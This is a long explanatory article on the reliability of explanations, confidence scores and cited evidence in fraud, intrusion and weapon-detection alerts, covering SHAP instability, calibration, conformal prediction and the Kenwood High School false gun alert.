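Sudjianto and Burakov use a simulation of credit decisions to show that the leading reason for a decision can change with the comparison group. A declined applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of her available credit. The missed payments accounted for most of her worse score when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Her use of credit came first when she was compared with passing applicants who had payment histories more like hers and used 27% of their credit on average. The missed payments counted for less in that comparison because a problem that the comparison group shares can't explain much of the difference in scores.

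Developers can also distort the baseline by accident. Fraud is so rare that they often add artificial fraud cases to the data before training. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) cites a warning by Zafar and Wu that adding these cases before separating the training and test data distorts the background data SHAP uses as its baseline. The breakdown then compares the alert with a population in which fraud is far more common than in the bank's actual payments.

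The best available response is to choose a comparison and tell the reader what it is. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) compares each refused applicant with a chosen reference point. In one case, the length of the credit history accounted for 59.5% of the difference in the model's output, and the number of recent credit inquiries for about 31%. These percentages are clear because the reader knows the reference point. For a fraud alert, the equivalent would be a line above the breakdown such as "compared with this customer's payments in the last 90 days".

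### Two runs, or two methods, on the same alert

Standard TreeSHAP gives the same breakdown every time for the same model and payment. Kernel SHAP relies on random samples, so its breakdown can change from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that confidently refuses a loan. In one run, the top three signals were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In a second run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, the current account and credit history.

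To measure how common this is, they ran the explanation five times per case, with 100 background cases in each run. For a neural network trained on a set of 45,000 borrowers, the leading signal differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the signal that usually ranked first did so in 96% to 97% of runs. The numerical values changed little, but several signals were nearly tied, so small changes could alter their order. Explanations of confident predictions were often unstable too, so a high score does not guarantee a stable explanation.

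*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that breakdowns fluctuated less as the background sample grew, and that the most and least important signals had more reliable ranks than those in the middle. Larger samples also take longer to process. Even with 100 background cases, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to produce one breakdown for each of 9,000 borrowers.

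A common shortcut replaces the background with a few typical cases found by clustering. Repeated runs then agree, but the explanation they agree on may differ from the one the full background gives. For a decision tree, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three signals with those from the full background. The disagreement exceeded their threshold in 89% of comparisons for the clustered background and 6% for random samples. They recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how much it varies. A reviewer could then see, for example, that a signal was "among the top three in four of five runs".

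Retraining a model can also change its explanations, even if it is a tree model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models of credit-card default and ranked the signals by their total contribution across all customers. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, while signals in the middle changed rank from model to model. If a bank retrains its fraud model every month, the signals listed lower in its explanations could change even when its customers behave as before.

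Different explanation methods can disagree even without random variation. For the new payee in the two-signal example, the Shapley share is 0.40, the LIME coefficient is 0.517, and the drop in score from replacing the payee is 0.75. All three are correct for the same alert, but they measure different things. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* examines how SHAP and LIME can also give different results depending on how developers encode a number, for instance as an exact amount or as a range.

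*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed met such conflicts in their daily work. They had no principled way to resolve the conflicts and relied on rules of thumb. The extent of disagreement varies. Psychoula and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP picked similar top signals for a card payment but ranked them differently. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in detecting risky cloud sessions, LIME and SHAP agreed on the top three signals in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases. Most of the conflicts involved two signals with nearly equal values. This is the most reassuring figure for security data, but the paper also says TreeSHAP is incompatible with the detector, an isolation forest, even though isolation forests consist of decision trees. This leaves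 some doubt about what the two methods were explaining.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. This saves the user from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, for example by giving separate shares of the credit to signals that matter only together.

Another option is to choose the method that best matches expert opinion. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* applied LIME, SHAP and two methods designed for neural networks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, to the same model of security alerts. It compared their results with five features that analysts considered important, including how often the triggering rule matches per day. DeepLIFT matched them best and also scored highest on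 the paper's other criteria. Agreement with analysts is evidence that an explanation is plausible. But a model may have learned to use something analysts would never look at, and a faithful method would then score badly. Measures that test faithfulness directly can also conflict with one another.

Psychoula and colleagues used a more basic check of whether the explanation reproduces the model's score. With many categorical features in the card data, LIME's approximation was often far from that score. Failing this check is a good reason to reject an explanation, but passing it does not show which of several breakdowns to present.

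### Short lists and stock phrases

Reviewers rarely see the full breakdown. The money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* calculates 280 contributions for each customer and passes the ten largest to the language model that writes the explanation. The other 270 can have a large combined effect. If each added just 0.01 to the log-odds, together they would add 2.7 and multiply the odds by about 15.

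Cutting the list can also hide the main reason for a score when signals are correlated. Suppose that a new device, browser, network address and location always appear together, and that the method splits a total of 0.40 equally among them, giving each 0.10. A top-three display might then show the new payee at 0.30, the amount at 0.20 and the unusual hour at 0.12. The reviewer would see none of the four correlated signals, even though the change of device was the largest reason for the score. Grouping the four signals before ranking would put the change of device first.

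American credit rules involve the same conflict between brevity and completeness. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), lenders in practice give refused applicants no more than four reasons, and neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a "principal" reason. Yet the official commentary, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes, forbids omitting any principal reason and requires the stated reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored. In an alert, a line giving the combined contribution of the omitted signals would at least show the reviewer how much is missing.

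The phrases can mislead even when the list is complete. For example, a model might score how closely the receiving account resembles accounts in past frauds, when the nearest phrase in the bank's catalogue is "unusual recipient". An analyst will probably take this to mean that the customer doesn't normally pay this person, which is a different claim and may be false.

Special values cause another kind of error. In the TalTech alert data, the number of times a rule matches per day is 0 if the rule first matched less than 24 hours ago. The phrase "this rule rarely triggers" would fit most low values but would be wrong for a rule that first matched this morning and has matched a thousand times since. A port number of −1 in these data means the alerts involved several ports. Someone who knows the data has to write separate phrases for such codes.

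Lenders have had this problem with the standard reasons on their refusal letters. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), states that lenders using complex models may not rely on the CFPB's sample checklist when the reasons on it don't accurately identify the real ones. The CFPB also considered a general reason such as "purchasing history" insufficient when a lender had reduced someone's credit because of specific behaviour. Designers of alert phrases could apply the same test by asking whether a phrase would still be true if the reviewer checked it against the feature's definition.

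### Why the worst-rebuilt feature may be innocent

Detectors trained only on normal behaviour often explain an alert by listing the features they reconstructed worst, but the largest error can be on a feature that is normal. Suppose a machine normally sends twice as much data as it receives, and a detector compresses each record into a single number, so it can reconstruct only records with this two-to-one ratio. A normal record has 0.4 sent and 0.2 received, on a common scale. An intruder copying files raises the amount sent to 0.9 and leaves the amount received unchanged. The closest record the detector can reconstruct is 0.8 sent and 0.4 received, so the error is 0.1 for data sent and 0.2 for data received, and the explanation ranks the unchanged feature first.

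| | Actual | Rebuilt | Squared error | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent (abnormal) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 20% |
| Data received (normal) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 80% |

The explanation would send the analyst to the incoming traffic. In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) measured how often the largest error falls on the wrong feature when using principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method of compression. He took records of 11 car specifications and set one value in each test record to the highest in the test set. The altered feature had the largest error in only 31.6% of trials. Shapley values that accounted for correlations between features did clearly better, ranking it first in 48.4% of trials and in the top three in 80.1%, but their top-ranked feature was still wrong in more than half of trials.

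This result seems to conflict with the network test by Lanvin and colleagues, in which SHAP located the altered feature less well than plain errors did. The treatment of correlation may explain part of the difference. Takeishi notes that the earlier method of applying Kernel SHAP to autoencoders assumes independent features, but an autoencoder can detect anomalies because features in normal data depend on each other. The two tests also used different data and detectors, so neither shows which method is better for network alerts. In ten standard anomaly detection datasets, Takeishi found that the plain errors and the Shapley values were usually strongly correlated, so the choice between them will often make little difference.

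An autoencoder can also rebuild an abnormal feature so well that it hardly appears in the reconstruction error. *Boosting Fine-Grained Visual Anomaly Detection with Coarse-Knowledge-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) attributes this to neural networks' ability to generalise beyond their training data.

These failures also occur in detectors that perform well. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) selected three detectors that performed well on time series with many measurements, and found that their scores for each measurement were hardly better than chance at identifying the abnormal ones. The results were worst for faults that affected about 4 to 12 measurements on average, and best for a type of fault that affected about 140. Analysts most need help with faults that affect few measurements, because they have so many normal ones to rule out.

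Training the network to fill in hidden parts of its input may help, since it then can't just copy an abnormal value to its output. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026), a masked autoencoder, which is trained this way, located abnormal sounds with a best F-score of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for a standard autoencoder. The F-score combines how much of the anomaly a method finds with how much of what it marks is abnormal, and 1 is perfect. The gain is modest and was measured on sound recordings, not payments or network traffic.

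### Do false alerts have different breakdowns?

Limited evidence suggests that the breakdowns for false alerts often look like those for true ones, so a reviewer may not be able to use them to dismiss false alerts. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, a manuscript awaiting peer review, used 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. It set the threshold so that the models flagged at most 1% of genuine payments, then measured the share of each SHAP breakdown that came from the three largest signals. That share averaged about 54% for true alerts and 55% for false ones. This comparison is crude, because two breakdowns can be equally concentrated on entirely different signals.

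The autoencoder in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) flagged 41 trading days on an Indian options market in 2024, including all ten that the regulator had linked to alleged manipulation. The signal breakdowns of the other 31 alerts had an average similarity of 0.99 to the typical breakdown of the ten, where 1 means the same proportions. Chen and Hybinette suggest that some of the 31 may be manipulation that the regulator missed, since it had first narrowed its detailed review to the 30 most profitable days.

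That is possible, but the similarity is weak evidence for it. The model has only three features, which received on average 40.5%, 39.0% and 20.5% of the credit. A breakdown that split the credit equally would still have a similarity of 0.96 to this average. Chen and Hybinette acknowledge that the shared pattern could be typical of extreme days in general. Two of the highest-scoring unconfirmed alerts fell on 4 and 5 June, when India's general-election results moved the market.

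The resemblance is also to be expected because the software derives the breakdown from the same model and features that produced the score, so the breakdown adds no new evidence about the payment. A genuine customer who sends a large sum to a new payee gets the same score and breakdown as a thief who does the same. Consistent with this, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) found no significant improvement in how well people judged alerts when they had SHAP explanations. To tell the customer from the thief, the reviewer needs evidence the model did not have, such as a phone call to the customer or the invoice behind the payment.

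## What does a confidence score on an alert mean?

The "91%" beside the signal breakdown for the £4,800 payment is calibrated if about 91% of payments with that score turn out to be fraud. A bank can check this by counting how many do. Many numbers on alerts would fail the check because they measure something other than the probability that the alert is true.

Some confidence scores only rank cases from less to more suspicious. Squaring every score would turn 0.90 into 0.81 and 0.50 into 0.25 without changing the order of the queue. A common measure of a detector's quality, the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, depends only on this order. A detector can therefore do very well on this measure even if the share of bad cases among those it scores 0.90 is far from 90%.

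A similarity score, such as one from facial recognition, measures how alike two things are. A language model's stated confidence is a number the model generates as part of its text. Either can appear on a screen as "90%", just as a calibrated probability can.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

Suppose a bank investigates 1,000 payments from the whole range of scores, not just those above the threshold, and groups them by score.

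| Score | Payments | Average score | Share fraudulent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of frauds in each group against the group's average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. These points all fall below it, so the model is overconfident.

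Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × | average score − share fraudulent |

Here *n* is the number of cases in a group and *N* is the total. In the table, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.14.

That average is a poor measure of calibration on alerts, which all come from the last row, where the gap is 0.30. In real traffic, the average understates that gap far more. If 99,900 of 100,000 payments have tiny, accurate scores and the other 100 are alerts with a gap of 0.30, the ECE is 0.0003. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even though a third of the confidence shown on every alert was unfounded. The bank should ask for the calibration of the scores its reviewers see.

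A well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which payments to review. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

The groups also need enough cases. With 100 payments in the last row, the observed 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points; with ten, it would be about 15. A group that covers a wide range of scores can also hide errors that cancel out, for example if scores near 0.80 are too low and scores near 0.99 are too high. Banks mostly learn the true outcome of payments they investigated, so the example includes payments from below the threshold.

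### How rebalanced training data inflates scores

Because fraud is rare, developers often discard most legitimate payments before training to make fraud a larger share of the data. The model then learns the frequency of fraud in the reduced data, so its scores are too high for real traffic.

Suppose 145 payments in real traffic are so alike that the model gives them all the same score, and 45 of them (31%) are frauds. For training, the developers keep every fraud but only one in 20 of the 100 legitimate payments, which leaves 5. Fraud now makes up 90% of the group, and a model that learns this rate perfectly gives each payment a score of 0.90.

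To undo the distortion, write *b* for the fraction of legitimate cases that the developers kept and *p* for the model's score. Keeping only a fraction *b* makes the odds of fraud, *p* / (1 − *p*), too high by a factor of 1/*b*. Multiplying the odds by *b* and converting them back to a probability gives

corrected probability = *b·p* / (*b·p* − *p* + 1)

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) set out this correction in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*. With *b* = 0.05, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.045 / 0.145, or 0.31. With *b* = 0.01, it becomes 0.08. If the bank in the running example had kept 5% of its legitimate payments, the "91%" on the alert should have been 34%.

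The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so when the threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.17, the bank raises exactly the same alerts as before. The inflated percentages mislead the people who read them, but the inflation is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the queue or the detection rate.

The formula assumes that the developers discarded legitimate payments at random and that the scores were calibrated for the reduced data. Giving each fraud extra weight in training inflates the odds in a similar way. If developers add artificial frauds instead, no exact formula applies, because these may not resemble real ones. Fitting the correction to payments in their natural proportions is more dependable.

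### Drift and recalibration

Scores that matched outcomes at launch can stop matching them. In the simplest case, frauds look the same as before but become rarer. If fraud falls to a fifth of its former rate, a payment that used to have even odds of being fraudulent now has odds of about one to five, or a probability of 17%, but the model still gives it a score of 0.50.

A change in how thieves work is harder to correct for. Suppose the model has learned that a new phone is a strong sign of fraud, and thieves then start controlling victims' own phones remotely. These new frauds get low scores. Payments from new phones still get high scores, even though a larger share of them now come from customers who have just bought a phone. Adjusting all the scores in the same way can't fix both errors, because the scores for the new frauds are too low and those for payments from new phones are too high.

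Recalibration uses recent outcomes to fit a new conversion from the model's score to the observed share of frauds. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, which is more flexible but needs more data. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, called the temperature. A temperature of 2 changes a score of 0.90 to 0.75. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident and that temperature scaling worked surprisingly well on image and text classification.

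Recalibration depends on recent outcomes, which can be late or wrong. Customers may report a fraud weeks after the payment, so a bank that recalibrates today is partly fitting the score to last month's payments. An analyst who wrongly clears a fraud also makes the score look less reliable than it is. Even a successful recalibration can't separate two payments with the same score, so it brings the percentage closer to the actual fraud rate without making the alerts more accurate. Reviewers also need to know when the score is recalibrated, because someone used to seeing 90% on a certain kind of case might dismiss the same case at 31%.

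### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the percentage with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For a payment, the set can be "fraud", "legitimate" or both.

To aim for 90%, the bank sets aside 99 payments with known outcomes that the model didn't see in training. For each one, it calculates a misfit, which is one minus the score the model gave to the correct answer. A fraud scored 0.70 has a misfit of 0.30. The bank sorts the 99 misfits and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.60. For a new payment, it keeps every answer with a misfit of at most 0.60. If the fraud score is 0.91, the bank keeps "fraud" (misfit 0.09) and drops "legitimate" (misfit 0.91). If the score is 0.50, it keeps both answers, and the reviewer can see that the model's score doesn't settle the case.

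If the new payment comes from the same source as the other 99, its misfit is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them all, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model will produce many sets that contain both answers.

However, the 90% is an average over all payments, almost all of which are legitimate. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, a system that always answered "legitimate" would be right 99.9% of the time and miss every fraud. A stricter version sets separate cutoffs for fraudulent and legitimate payments, so that at least 90% of each group get a set containing the right answer.

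The guarantee limits the error rate separately for actual frauds and for legitimate payments, so it still doesn't make a "fraud" answer 90% likely to be right. If 100 of 100,000 payments are frauds, up to 10% of the legitimate ones, or 9,990, could get the answer "fraud" without breaking the guarantee. Even if all 100 frauds got it too, only about 1% of the "fraud" answers would be correct.

The same ranking argument works for detectors trained only on normal records. If 999 normal records are set aside for comparison and a new record's error is larger than all of theirs, a normal record would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking that high. That limits false alarms among normal records, but 1 in 1,000 isn't the probability that this record is harmless. All these guarantees require new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, so drift can break them as it breaks calibration.

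### When the percentage measures likeness

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. Suppliers scale the result differently, so percentages from two systems may not be comparable. Every alert in Ilford was correct at a threshold of 0.64, but the "85 percent match" with Jalil Richardson was wrong.

The chance that a match is the right person also depends on the size of the search. Suppose photographs of two different people score 85% or above for similarity in one comparison out of 100,000. A search of a million photographs would then return about ten strangers. If the culprit's photograph is also returned, he is one of about eleven candidates, but if his photograph isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. The software would display the same percentage in both cases, and it can't determine whether the culprit is in the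 database.

In September 2023, a casino in Reno, Nevada, told police that its software had found a "100% match" between a customer, Jason Killinger, and a man it had banned. According to Killinger's later lawsuit, the officer arrested him despite his valid driving licence, and fingerprints then confirmed his identity. A score of 100% means at most that two pictures are as alike as the software can measure. Reading it as certainty about identity made the licence, which was better evidence, look like a forgery.

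### When a language model states its confidence

A language model that investigates an alert can provide a percentage in two ways. It generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so software can read the probability the model gave to the word "fraud". A user can also ask the model how confident it is, and the model writes a figure such as "95%". The model generates that figure like the rest of its answer, and the figure may not be based on a count of past successes.

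OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested the model's word probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions. The training that turned the model into an assistant raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.007 to 0.074, so the probabilities matched the model's accuracy less closely.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the percentages assistant models stated were often better calibrated than their word probabilities. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that stated percentages were overconfident, with most between 80% and 100% and in multiples of five. These results are compatible, since stated percentages can be better calibrated than word probabilities and still be poorly calibrated. If nearly every case came with a figure above 80%, a reviewer would see little difference between a good case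 and a bad one.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions, gave more extreme results. The models in its original tests answered only a small share correctly but usually stated high confidence, with calibration errors above 70%. The questions were chosen because leading models got them wrong, so this figure exaggerates overconfidence on ordinary questions. It may be more representative of a model that receives only the alerts that simpler software could not resolve, because those are also the hard cases.

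Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, and exam questions differ from fraud cases, so the figures can't be applied to a current alert system. But a bank can run the same test itself by recording each percentage the model states, waiting for the outcome and building the same table as for any other score. Another common measure is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would score 100%.

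### The alert at Kenwood High School

In 2023, Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced Omnilert, software that searches images from school cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended process. Trained staff in the district's safety department validate or cancel each alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Principals receive the alerts and cancellations to keep them informed.

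On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been eating a bag of Doritos, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at an image of him, decided that it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and forwarded it to the school district. The times below come from the district, except for the dispatch time, which comes from IBTimes UK's account of a later lawsuit, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

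| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

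Officers with guns drawn ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them, but found no gun. IBTimes UK reports that the officers searched all four, while CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that they searched only one.

The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. According to their complaint, the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot of Allen holding the bag and sent it to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to his colleagues. The students also allege that the alert had a 90% confidence rating. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

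WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports the suit's claim that the principal overrode the cancellation, while the district said that she did not know about it. In November 2025, The Baltimore Banner described the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal had followed a link in a text message to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed that text only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

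The alert's status mattered more here than its rating. Three people had looked at the image and rejected the alert within two minutes, and after that a 90% rating should not have mattered. When officers arrived, they were responding to a report of an armed person, and the report mentioned neither the software's uncertainty nor the cancellation. The suit says they had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

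It is unclear what the 90% measured. Object detectors commonly give each object they find a number between 0 and 1, and that number is a probability only if someone has calibrated it on images like those from the school's cameras. Even with calibrated scores, about one in ten alerts rated 90% would be false, so a single false alert can't show that the rating was inflated.

The inspector general also reported that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required notifying the police. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of alerts rated 90%. Suppose 25 of 3,000 alerts required notifying the police. If the software rated only those 25 at 90%, every alert with that rating was justified, but if it rated all 3,000 at 90%, fewer than one in a hundred was. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth unless the district publishes the number of alerts at each rating and how many of them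 showed a gun.

The figure also does not quite mean that 99% of alerts were false positives, as The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* takes it to. Some alerts that need no call to the police may show a toy gun, or a real one that an officer is entitled to carry, and suppliers may count these as successes. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, told Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". Even so, most of the district's alerts were probably false, because guns very rarely appear in view of a school camera.

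A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Accounts put the number of cameras at 7,000 to 9,500, so each camera would produce about one false alert every two years. That rate is low, but it still adds up to thousands of false alerts a year. Omnilert said in response to the suit that it built the system to send anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This threshold is defensible, but it means that an alert is a reason for someone to check an image, and a 90% rating beside it suggests something much stronger.

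The inspector general found no bias in the system, reasoning that the software analyzes the moving object and not a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule out bias, because a detector that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes with, for example, dark skin in poor light. Comparing false-alert rates between groups, under similar lighting and on similar cameras, would provide better evidence. Confidence scores can be calibrated for all students together and still be too high for some of them.

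Accounts of what triggered the alert also conflict. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's color and the way Allen was holding it. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" but reacted to the movement of Allen's hand, including its position and angle, as he held an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers. In a television interview quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025), Allen described holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out". He told reporters that the image looked nothing like a gun, and WMAR-2 News reports that several officers who studied it at the scene also thought it looked more like a bag.

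Both explanations mention how he held the bag, so each may describe part of the same cause. The score might have been high only because that hand position and that shine appeared together. But a person who points out what looks like a gun in the image is describing how it looks to a human, and the software may have relied on something else.

An experiment could decide between the two accounts. An engineer would need the original video frames, the version of the model that was running that evening and the threshold in use. The engineer could then run the model on one version of the image with the bag removed and the hand left in place, and on another with only the lighting and colours changed. If the score stayed high with an empty hand, the inspector general's account would be right. If it fell sharply when only the lighting and colours changed, the company's would be. If each change on its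 own brought the score below the threshold, the alert depended on both. Because a model can react to traces left by editing, the engineer should repeat the test with staged photographs from the same camera. The hand's movement could have mattered only if the software compares successive frames. If it scores each frame separately, it could have used only the hand's position and angle. Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

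## Do the records an alert points to show what the model relied on?

A reviewer can open a record and read it, which makes an evidence reference easier to check than a percentage. But reading the record settles only part of what the reference implies. A reference can pass or fail three separate tests:

- Existence: the record exists, and the alert quotes it correctly.
- Support: the record supports the statement attached to it.
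- Dependence: the model's output depended on the record and would have been different without it.

Suppose a small furniture importer's account receives £48,500 from eleven people in three days and sends £47,000 abroad on the fourth. A monitoring model scores the account 0.88, above the threshold of 0.80. The alert makes three statements, each with a reference. An engineer then reruns the model once for each record, with that record removed from the input.

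| Statement in the alert | Record | Score without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven people paid in £48,500 within three days | Payments, 3 to 5 June | 0.31 |
| The account sent £47,000 abroad the next day | Transfer, 6 June | 0.52 |
| The business changed its address twice this year | Customer file, 12 May | 0.88 |

All three references pass the existence and support tests. The change of address fails the dependence test because the score stays at 0.88 without it. An analyst might spend an hour checking the change of address and feel reassured, although the model would have flagged the account without it.

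Software can check that a cited record exists, and a reviewer can read it to judge whether it supports the alert. Testing whether the model relied on the record means running the model again without it, which reviewers usually can't do. This test can also mislead when the same information appears in more than one record. If the foreign transfer appears in two logs that both feed the model, deleting either one alone leaves the score at 0.88, so both look irrelevant. The engineer has to delete both copies together to see whether the model relied on the transfer.

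The test result can also depend on which output is tested, because in many systems one model raises the alert and another writes about it. If the second model took the sentence about the address straight from the customer file, that sentence depended on the record even if the score did not.

### Similar past cases

Some alerts point to an earlier case, such as "compare case 4471 (confirmed fraud)". Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, tested a way of choosing such cases at the Dutch bank Rabobank. Their software retrieves the past transactions most like the new one and plots them as dots, coloured by their true outcome and spaced by similarity. If most of the nearest dots are false alarms, the new alert is less trustworthy.

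A model can treat two payments with similar feature values differently. If a decision tree splits first on whether the amount exceeds $10,000, two payments that differ only in amount can end up in different branches. Weerts and colleagues therefore compared SHAP breakdowns as well as feature values. Two payments have similar breakdowns when the same signals moved their scores by similar amounts.

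In a test of the method, simulated analysts estimated the chance of fraud as the share of frauds among the retrieved cases, weighting each case by one divided by its distance so that closer cases counted for more. With a fraud at distance 1 and genuine payments at distances 2 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the estimate is 1 / 1.75, or 57%. On the bank's fraud data and two of three public datasets, these estimates were mostly better than the model's own score at ranking true alerts above false ones. Matching by SHAP breakdown worked best on three of the four datasets. On the fraud data, the estimates typically needed at least 20 or so retrieved cases to beat the model's score, which suggests that a single "compare case 4471" is weak evidence.

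It is uncertain whether real analysts would use the plot this way. Four Rabobank analysts tried it in a dashboard and rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average, but the study did not measure their decisions.

Weerts and colleagues wanted to show whether an alert deserves trust, not why the model raised it. The retrieved cases generally fail the dependence test. A trained random forest doesn't look up old cases when it scores a payment, so deleting case 4471 from the archive doesn't change the score, and retraining without that case would usually change it little. A nearest-neighbour model is an exception, because it calculates the score from the retrieved cases.

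The support test is also difficult in money-laundering work, because a bank often never learns whether its suspicion was right. A past case that an analyst closed without action may have been laundering that nobody proved. Weerts and colleagues recommend marking such unverified cases on the plot, for example in a separate colour.

### Paths and subgraphs

Some detectors take a graph as input, because laundering and intrusions often involve chains of events. In a payment graph, the points are accounts and the links are payments. A graph neural network summarises each account from its own features and those of the accounts it is linked to. Repeating this step carries information across several links. An explanation can point to a subgraph, a small set of links that mattered most to the score.

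GNNExplainer (2019) searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the model's output. It gives every link a weight between 0 and 1, runs the model on the weighted graph, and adjusts the weights over many rounds to keep the original prediction, with a penalty for keeping too many links. Formally, it maximises the mutual information between the reduced graph and the prediction. For the furniture importer, the weight of an ordinary rent payment would fall towards 0 because the score stays high without it, while the foreign transfer would keep a weight near 1.

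The eleven incoming payments are harder to identify in full. If any eight are enough to keep the score high, the method may keep only eight, and which eight it keeps may depend on its random starting point. An analyst who takes the list as complete would overlook three of the payers.

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) applied GNNExplainer and two related methods to KAIROS, an intrusion detector that builds a graph from a computer's activity log. The graph's points are programs, files and network connections, and its links are events, such as one program starting another. KAIROS predicts the type of each event from its context and treats a large prediction error as a sign of intrusion. PROVEX takes the 25 events with the largest errors in each 15-minute window and looks for the links that contributed most to those errors.

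Their test case was a recorded attack from 2018, in which a web server started a command shell that then contacted an outside address. They tested directly whether KAIROS relied on each link by deleting one link at a time and running KAIROS again.

| Deleted link | Importance according to PROVEX | Change in anomaly score | Does the alert remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server to command shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
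| Shell to a library file in a temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell to an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Remote-login service to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler to a temporary folder | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

Deleting any one of the top three links cancelled the alert, so all three pass the dependence test. The five score reductions add up to far more than 100%, so the links must have raised the score largely in combination.

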